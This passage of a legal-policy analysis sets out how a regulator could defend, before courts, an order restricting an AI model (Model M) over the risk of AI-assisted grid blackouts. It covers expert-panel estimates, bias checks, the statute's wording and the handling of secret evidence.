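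Stating the value choices separately shows how much the order depends on them. If the regulator had set the limit at one in 50 years, the same panel would have given only a 43% chance that the rate was above it, and the order would fail a "more likely than not" test. The developer can also dispute the comparison with insurers, since their rule protects policyholders when a company goes bankrupt and has nothing to do with blackouts. But because the regulator's reason is written down, the developer can challenge it and a court can check whether it is rational.

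The entry on the effect of the order supports a narrow remedy. The regulator doesn't need to ban Model M, because attackers who used it only to make more attempts and get into office networks would cause 30 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.0036, such blackouts a year. Under State Farm, an American regulator has reason to record that it considered this narrower alternative to a ban, and EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

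The dissent shows which evidence would be most useful to collect next. Exercises could test whether operators can switch to manual control, but the regulator would need about 500 realistic exercises without a blackout to show with 95% confidence that the chance of one is below 0.6%. In practice, the regulator will have to combine a few exercises with engineers' reasons for expecting manual control to work or fail.

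### If the developer says the panel was biased

The developer might point out that people who study attacks on power grids tend to think them likely. The regulator should be able to produce its selection rules, the list of people who declined, and every expert's declared interests. It can also recalculate the result without each expert in turn, as Industrial Economics did, to show that no one person produced it.

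Removing one expert at a time does not reveal a bias that the whole panel shares. A better check is to calculate how large a shared bias would have to be to overturn the finding. The central estimate is 3.24 times the limit, so the finding holds if the panel has overestimated the rate threefold, but not fourfold.

That margin is smaller than it looks. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the median forecast of success with AI was about five times too high, and the developer would certainly mention this. The regulator could answer that its panel had seen Model M tested on a simulated network, while the forecasters had to predict how people would use AI in a laboratory. That answer is fair for the crossing into the control systems but weak for the later stages, which nobody has tested. A second panel, including some members nominated by the developer, would make the finding considerably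 stronger.

### If the developer says the risk is speculative

The developer will point out that no one has yet caused a blackout like this with AI. But even if the estimate of 0.0162 blackouts a year is right, there is about an 85% chance of seeing none in ten years.

The regulator also has to show that the risk is more than conjecture. It can cite test results on whether attackers could get into the control systems and repair records on how long a blackout would last. The 2% chance that attackers inside the control systems cause a blackout is the easiest number to challenge, because it rests mainly on engineers' judgement and two of the four grid specialists reject it. The regulator should explain in the finding why it preferred the majority's figure. If its only reason is that ten experts outnumber two, a judge could fairly ask why cyber specialists' votes counted on a question about running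 a power grid.

The developer may have a better chance by arguing over what the law's wording means. Suppose the statute had said "damage" without mentioning lost business, and a judge decided that only repairs counted. If repairs after a long blackout cost $300 million, the finding would fail even if every estimate in it were correct. The regulator can prepare by asking the panel to estimate repair costs and lost business separately, and by recording whether the risk is significant under each reading.

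### If key evidence is secret

The estimate of 30 attempts a year might come partly from intelligence about foreign groups. The regulator could not publish that intelligence, and the developer would object that it cannot respond to evidence it has not seen.

American judges can read classified evidence in private, but a finding is safer if it does not depend on it. When the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok in January 2025, it relied on the public record, not the government's classified evidence. In the Ralls case of 2014, an appeals court held that a company ordered to sell its wind farms had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. The EU's top court took a similar approach to sanctions in the Kadi case of 2013. Under that ruling, if the authorities withhold evidence for security reasons, judges can examine it and decide how much weight to give it,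 given that the person affected could not respond to it.

The regulator should therefore work out how much of the finding would remain without the secret material. Public reports might support a figure of only ten attempts a year. With that figure, the central estimate would be 0.0054 blackouts, still just above the limit, and the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit would fall from 84% to about 53%. That would barely pass a "more likely than not" test, so the regulator would have good reason to look for more public evidence before issuing the order.

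The regulator would also want to keep Model M's test tasks secret, for the same reasons as in the federal cyber tests. It can let the developer's specialists inspect the tasks under a confidentiality order, so they can challenge a badly designed test without making it public.
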